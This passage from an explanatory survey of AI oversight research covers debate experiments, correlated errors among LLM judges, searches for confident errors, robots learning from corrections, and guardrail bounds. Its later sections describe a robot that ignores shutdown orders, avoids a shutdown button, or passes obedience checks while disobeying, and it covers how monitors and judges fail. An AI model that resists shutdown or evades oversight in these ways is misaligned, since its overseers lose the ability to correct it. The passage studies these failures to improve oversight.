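| One adviser, assigned either answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater defending the correct answer more than the one defending the wrong answer. In consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

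Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, science and questions about images. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one chosen at random. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. When only the debaters could see the source text, judges also did better with debate than when answering alone, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed.

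In both studies, one of the two answers was always correct. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that everyone with unlimited time had answered correctly and found unambiguous. The 88% figure therefore applies only to pairs that include a correct answer.

Pairs without a correct answer could be common if the models themselves generated the answers. On the contest problems that Ma and Zhang used, even sets of 16 samples contained no correct answer 12% of the time, and sets of two would lack one more often.

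Debate is supposed to work because defending the truth gives a debater an advantage. When both answers are wrong, neither debater has that advantage, though each can still truthfully attack the other's answer. A good judge might conclude from these attacks that both answers are wrong, but a test that requires a choice would not record that conclusion. A weaker judge might reason that a flaw in one debater's case makes the other's answer right.

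Letting a debater choose a side doesn't fix this. In Kenton and colleagues' "open debate", one debater argues for whichever of the two answers it prefers, and its opponent argues for the other. Judges were much better at rejecting the first debater's mistakes in open debate than when the same kind of model advised them alone. But whenever the first debater chose the wrong answer, its opponent was arguing for the right one.

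More recent experiments have mostly kept the two-answer format. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) bases its debates on those of Kenton and colleagues and has the judge determine "the correct side". Participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human judges, read that "only one of the answer choices can be correct" and that a flaw in the argument for one choice does not prove the other. The second point is good advice, but it doesn't help a judge who has to pick one of two wrong answers.

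*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) varies the judges' starting beliefs, with about half beginning with a correct general belief and half with an incorrect one. People corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI models did not. Recovering from a wrong belief is easier when someone is arguing for the right answer, so these results don't show how the judges would respond if nobody argued for it.

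### Debates in which the judge can reject the answer

No published experiment appears to have assigned wrong answers to both debaters and tested whether the judge rejects both. Such an experiment would be easy to run by deleting the correct answer from the pair, as Kim and Jung did with exam options. Their results suggest that a model judge would sometimes choose a wrong answer even when the instructions allowed it to refuse.

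In the closest experiment, from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the models write their own answers. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge marks the solution correct or incorrect. These two verdicts cover every possibility, so the judge no longer has to assume that one of the models is right.

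The researchers used 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, for which they could check every solution automatically. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives each verdict a score based on missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two scores, so a judge that approves everything scores low. The table compares debate with a proposer that defends its solution without a critic.

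| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The small changes in the second and third rows are not statistically significant, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

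Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases. With a critic, the figure fell to between 16% and 31%. There were only five pairings, so other differences between the models could also explain which ones benefited.

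A single criticism helped the judge about as much as a full debate. Later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so an overseer could get most of the gain without them.

Even in the open format, rejecting a wrong solution doesn't produce a right one. The same model also proposes and criticizes the solutions, so a firm misconception may survive the criticism. The critics did mostly err by approving wrong solutions rather than by inventing objections to right ones.

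### Three judges, nine judges

If both answers are wrong and the judges have to choose one, every vote is wrong, and adding judges can only make the wrong result look better supported. If judges can reject an answer, the benefit of adding more judges depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. Exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time.

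Now suppose that 10% of answers contain a trap that causes all three judges to err. On the other 90%, each judge is independently wrong one time in nine, so each is still wrong 20% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| One judge wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 73.3% |
| Error rate when all three agree | 1.5% | 13.8% |
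| Majority of nine wrong | 2.0% | 10.1% |

The majority vote of three is only slightly worse with the trap, but unanimous votes become much less trustworthy. They also become more common, so the panel looks more reliable. Going from three judges to nine removes most of the independent errors but not the errors caused by the trap. Deep ensembles fail in the same way when all their networks share a bias.

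Real models resemble the second column more than the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published results on two sets of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| Source of results | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
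| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Switching to a better judge from another company may therefore remove fewer shared errors than hoped.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If each model had picked one of the nine wrong options at random, the most popular would have received about 23% of the votes on a typical question. Its actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. Where every model chose the same option, the answer key may sometimes be wrong, but a wrong key and a shared mistake would produce the same votes.

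For panels of judges, one can express the loss as a number of effective votes. If $k$ judges are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, in the sense that its average vote is equally variable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models. The formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

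All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. An overseer who accepted every unanimous verdict would miss the error on all 51 items.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also bias judges' scores. A judge without an answer key tends to approve a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. It can also reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues tested an extreme version by using each judge's own answers as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

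Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much similarity affects a judge's scores. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA, is

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

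Take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. (The full version uses the models' probabilities for every option instead of only their choices.)

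Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured how similar each model was to each judge using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's scores and the models' similarity to it averaged 0.84. Better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, so they then controlled for accuracy. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant.

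In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, ranked two models in the wrong order. It marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but on the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact correlations may differ for newer models.

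Choosing a judge from a different model family sounds like an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models from five families. They measured false agreement, which is how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

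$$\text{false agreement}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. If both models are wrong 20% of the time and $\rho$ is 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving $\rho$ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

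The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments with probes trained on the models' activations. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Accuracy seems to matter more than family when choosing a second judge, as it did when a second model checked mathematics answers.

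### Searching for confident errors

Agreement and high confidence hide some errors, so an overseer has to look for them deliberately. Researchers call an error that a model makes with high confidence an unknown unknown. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that routine checks tend to miss these errors because people review only the cases the model is unsure about, such as a photo that may or may not show a cat.

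*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game that paid online workers to find web pages a classifier would get wrong, such as hate speech it would rate as harmless. Workers earned more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. They found confident errors at a higher rate than people who checked randomly chosen pages, and some of the errors formed groups with a common cause. The game works because people can search using knowledge the classifier lacks, such as the coded language of a hate group.

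*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016; conference version 2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, automates the choice of which confident predictions a person should check. The method groups a model's confident predictions by easily described features they share, has a person check a few from different groups, and then uses more of the remaining checks on groups where errors turn up. In one test, the training photos showed black dogs and non-black cats, so the model was likely to label a white dog as a cat. The method found more confident errors than simpler ways of choosing cases did with the same number of checks.

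An invented example shows why grouping helps. Suppose a model makes 10,000 confident predictions, in ten groups of 1,000, and 500 are wrong. One group, the white dogs, contains 400 of the errors. Checking 100 predictions at random finds about five errors. Checking five from each group finds about two among the white dogs and perhaps one elsewhere. Using the other 50 checks on white dogs finds about 20 more.

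The advantage disappears if the groups don't separate the errors from the rest. If the descriptions mention background and pose but not colour, white dogs will be scattered across all ten groups. An overseer also still needs a random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong overall, because this search concentrates on the worst cases. In the example, about a fifth of the checked predictions are wrong, compared with 5% of all confident predictions.

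Later work combines the two approaches. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019), an algorithm learns simple rules that roughly describe when the model is confident, and workers look for cases that contradict them. A rule might be that anything with pointed ears is a cat. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes Google's CATS4ML challenge, which rewarded participants who searched a large public collection and found photos that image models labelled wrongly.

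Gorbett and colleagues check whether two models share an error without needing an answer key. They give each model two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, whichever statement is false.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true statement, so the check proves that they share at least six errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true statement, so the check can't prove a shared error. A model trained to be consistent would produce fewer contradictions, so the check would prove less even if the model was wrong just as often. In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written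 answers were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were.

To find the remaining errors, the researchers trained a detector on the models' activations to rank the claims both models had accepted by how likely they were to be false. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claim it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using one model's, and an ordinary probe for truth did better than either. A person could use the detector to decide which accepted claims to check first, but would still need to check some that it ranked as safe.

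## Learning a person's goal from corrections when that goal is not on the robot's list

An overseer who finds an error usually wants to correct the system as well as the output. The simplest way to correct a robot arm is to take hold of it and push. The robot can treat the push as evidence about what the person wants and update its beliefs over a list of possible goals. If the person's real goal isn't on the list, the robot may learn something the person never meant to teach.

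Designers usually build the list from features, measurable aspects of the task such as path length or a cup's height above the table. Each goal is a set of weights on these features, and the cost of a path is the weighted sum of its feature values.

### A detour around the laptop

Suppose a robot is learning to carry a cup of coffee across a desk. It considers two goals, "take a short path" and "stay low". The person cares about neither and wants to keep the coffee away from a laptop, so they guide the arm around it. The robot compares three routes, with these invented costs:

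| Route | Cost under "short path" | Cost under "stay low" |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 0 | 3 |
| Down to the desk, then past the laptop's edge | 3 | 0 |
| Around the laptop | 4 | 2 |

The usual model of the person assumes that they choose cheap routes more often than expensive ones:

$$P(\text{route}\mid\text{goal},\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta\times\text{cost of route}}}{\sum_{\text{all routes}}e^{-\beta\times\text{cost}}}.$$

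The number β sets how closely the person follows the goal. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is very high, they almost always take the route that best fits the goal. Most methods fix β in advance.

With β fixed at 2, the detour has a probability of 1.8% under "stay low" and 0.03% under "short path". Neither goal explains the detour well, but it is about 54 times more probable under "stay low". If the goals started out equally probable, the detour raises the probability of "stay low" to 98%, and a second detour raises it to 99.97%. The robot will then carry the coffee low, right past the laptop's edge.

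### Estimating how well the goals fit

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates β along with the goal. In the laptop example, let β be either 2 or 0, with equal prior probability. At β = 0, each of the three routes has a probability of one third, which is far higher than 1.8%. After one detour, β = 0 has a probability of 97%, and "stay low" has only 51%. The second detour makes the robot more confident that its goals don't fit, whereas it made the robot more confident in the wrong goal when the robot didn't estimate β.

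The robot can respond to a low β by stopping to ask, ignoring the correction, or learning less from it. A low β works like a catch-all with a flat likelihood, so it also misses modest errors. If the person's detours ran along the desktop, their cost under "stay low" would be 0, and ten of them would bring the probability of "stay low" back to 98%, even with β free to vary.

When the person guides the arm from start to finish in a full demonstration, the robot can do this calculation afterwards. Bobu and colleagues used 19 combinations of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sample paths in place of all possible paths. They kept the overall size of the weights fixed, because doubling every weight and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged.

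A push during a task requires a faster method:

1. Work out how the push would change the path, and so the features.
2. Find the smallest push that would have produced the same change in features.
3. Estimate β from the difference between the two pushes:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ the smallest equivalent one, $k$ the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ a weight on effort. Suppose the only listed feature is height, and someone pushes with a strength of 10. If a push of 9.5 straight down would have lowered the cup as much, the difference in squares is 9.75. If most of the force went sideways and a push of 3 would have been enough, the difference is 91 and the estimate of β is about one-ninth as large. The person probably meant the sideways force to achieve something that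 isn't on the list.

4. Convert the estimate into a probability $p$ that a listed feature explains the push. This step needs earlier pushes for which researchers know what the person was trying to correct.
5. Update the weights in proportion to $p$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\alpha\,p\,(\Phi_{\text{corrected}}-\Phi_{\text{planned}}).$$

The weights are $\theta$, the feature totals of the two paths are $\Phi$, and the step size is $\alpha$. Standard methods assume $p$ is always 1. If $p$ is 0.1, the robot makes a tenth of the usual change.

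### What happened with a real arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

When participants tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the robot's list, β was low and no goal was clearly more likely than the others. But when the researchers changed the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other participants' paths passed close to the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations lowered that confidence.

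The method also made the opposite mistake when participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal that was on the list. Most lowered the cup gradually, but under the robot's cost formula, the best path drops to the table immediately and stays there. A smooth, natural movement therefore looked like a poor attempt, and a single demonstration did not clearly identify the goal, although all 12 together did.

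So a low β can mean that the goal is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that the robot has the wrong model of how people move. In the laptop example, someone who wanted the cup low but steered badly around the laptop would produce the same probabilities as someone protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of the person. They add that longer lists make missing goals harder to detect, because some wrong goal will usually fit any one correction. Only many varied corrections are likely to rule out all the wrong goals.

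In the main user study, 12 new participants corrected the arm while it ran the new method and while it ran a standard one that keeps β fixed. They had to lower the cup or turn it upright. In half the tasks, the feature they were correcting was on the robot's list. The researchers showed them the desired path beforehand so that everyone would teach the same goal.

When the feature was missing from the robot's list, the new method got significantly closer to the desired feature values (p = 0.001) and its weights changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was on the list, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That fits the design, since ignoring a correction keeps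 the robot from learning something wrong but does not teach it what the person wanted.

### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects that its list is inadequate can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person teaches a new feature by guiding the robot's arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach "distance from the laptop", they start above the laptop and move away. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls steadily along these paths, and the robot adds it to the list. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks for a new feature whenever its estimate of the fit parameter β is below a threshold. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people teach by moving objects instead of the arm. Because the robot's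 motion stays the same, only the object that moved can explain the correction.

These methods depend on the robot noticing that something is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the feature is on the list but the demonstrations provide little information about it. The method gives each feature its own β. If people's distance from the laptop varies widely, they may not care about that distance, or they may have been busy keeping the cup upright. Both explanations fit the demonstrations equally well, so the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

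In a study with 12 people, naming the feature raised a score of how well the robot's learned goal matched the true one by 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without explanation lowered it by 0.018, and first showing people the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The improvement is small, and the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. In separate simulations, a language model picked the relevant features from a list of eight, and it could remove features but not add any. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses the same kind of detection to choose questions, also assumes that the robot has a list of candidate features.

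### When should the robot obey?

A robot that infers a person's goals may decide that an order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the robot's model is right and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the robot does better on average by acting on its best estimate of the person's goals than by always obeying.

A missing feature can reverse this. Suppose three routes take 10, 12 and 15 seconds, and a person orders the 12-second one because it is the only route that avoids the laptop. If travel time is the only feature on the robot's list, no weight on time makes the 12-second route the best choice, because a preference for speed favors the 10-second route and a preference for slowness favors the 15-second one. The robot will therefore disobey the order, whatever weight it has learned.

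In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This advice conflicts somewhat with Bobu and colleagues' finding that a longer list makes a missing goal harder to detect.

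Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to check whether it has the right features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. If it has the right features and uses one common method of estimating the goal, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were missing.

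### Ignoring an order to shut down

The most important order to obey is the one to shut down. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that a robot unsure of its goal has a reason to accept shutdown, because the order is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how this reason can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's goals while learning what they are.)

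In Carey's example, a safe action earns 1 point. A risky action earns 2 points or loses 50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action earns either 2 or 54. Since both are better than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The robot therefore loses 50 points in 5% of cases, which lowers the average across all cases by 2.5 points. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2 points, the overall average would be −0.6.

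Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to respond to it, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by continuing. Carey notes that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior would cause the same problem. Suppose the programming is correct, but the robot gives zero prior probability to the values under which the risky action loses 50 points. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so when the person orders a shutdown, the robot has to conclude that they made a mistake.

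Hard-coding the robot's response to the button works better. The person orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot then scores 1 point and a faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty robot may avoid the place where the button works. Rewarding it for shutting down can make working robots shut down too. A reward equal to what it would have earned by continuing also fails if avoiding the button brings even a small gain.

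The check on the first ten orders doesn't solve this. Carey describes a robot whose software treats two different actions as one. The person always orders the better action, and the robot records every prediction as correct. But when it acts alone, it always performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the robot passes the check and never shuts down.

Carey's preferred solution is a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system has serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to disable the module, and ensuring this is still the hard part. *Human Control* (2023) later set out conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. The agent's observations must determine the relevant hidden facts with certainty, it must know everything the person observed, and the person must never ask for an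 unnecessary shutdown. Few real systems could meet all of these conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related impossibility result for agents that only maximise expected reward, in a setting where the programmed reward stays positive even in states people consider catastrophic.

### A bound on the risk of harm

A guardrail is a separate check that can block an AI system's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that compares theories of how the world works. It assumes that one of the theories is correct, but that we don't know which. Averaging the theories' predictions could hide harm that the correct theory predicts, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic prediction from any theory that is still plausible.

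To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $I_\alpha$ be the theories it keeps, $\tau^*$ the true theory and $D$ the data so far. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every time step and for every proposed action $x$:

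$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\le\max_{\tau\in I_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D),\qquad\text{provided that }\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*).$$

Here is an invented example with four theories that started out equally probable.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 40% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average is about 6%. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the guardrail keeps A, B and C, so the bound is 40%. The true theory's prior is 0.25, so $\delta$ has to be more than 0.2, and the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 80%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 raises that probability to almost 96%, but the guardrail then keeps D as well, which raises the bound to 90% and leads to more false alarms.

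The assumption is in the last term, $P(\tau^*)$, the prior probability of the true theory. If that theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero, and no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. The calculation would still output 40%, even if the action were certain to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues state openly that they assume the true theory is among the candidates. They note that if it is missing, and the data are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior settles on the listed theories closest to the truth, as it does with evolutionary trees. The bound can still fail, because the theory that best predicts the data as a whole may be badly wrong about a rare kind of harm. They list the missing truth as an open problem, and hope that guardrails can eventually use partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory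 has to describe everything correctly.

The experiment didn't test a missing theory, because the guardrail considered all 1,024 possible reward rules, including the true one. A simulated agent chose among ten options and "died" if its reward exceeded a limit. With a low $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, and the agent often died. For options with a 50% chance of causing death, a high $\alpha$ usually led the guardrail to underestimate the danger, even though its candidates included the true rule.

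### Putting every theory on the list

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a larger design called Scientist AI. Its core is a neural network trained to estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no reward for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

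They still assume that a correct theory is among the candidates, but make the list enormous. A theory can be any combination of language, mathematics and computer code, of any length. They argue that this covers every known scientific model. Shorter theories get exponentially higher priors.

This makes it much more plausible that the list includes the truth, but the truth may have a tiny prior. If the prior halves with each extra bit, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a probability of about $10^{-301}$. In the 2024 bound, $\alpha$ would have to be smaller still, and the guardrail would have to consider a huge number of improbable theories, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action. A practical system can't examine them all. Scientist AI can improve an answer by averaging over a small sample of explanatory statements that another part of the system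 proposes, but the relevant hazard may be missing from that sample.

The 2026 paper's main theorem addresses a different risk, that training accidentally produces a network that hides danger in a coordinated way. It bounds the probability of this by the share of such networks among those with similar training error, multiplied by how much training could increase that share. But the theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what would really happen, so if the posterior gives a hazard a low probability, a network that gives it the same low probability counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

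*AI and World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about Scientist AI and Engineer AI, the alternative it proposes, because any proof that a system is safe depends on a model of the world. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the predictor's assessments with different kinds of controls that are partly independent of it. A small verified shutdown module like the one Carey proposes could be one such control, because it would work even if every theory the predictor considered was wrong.
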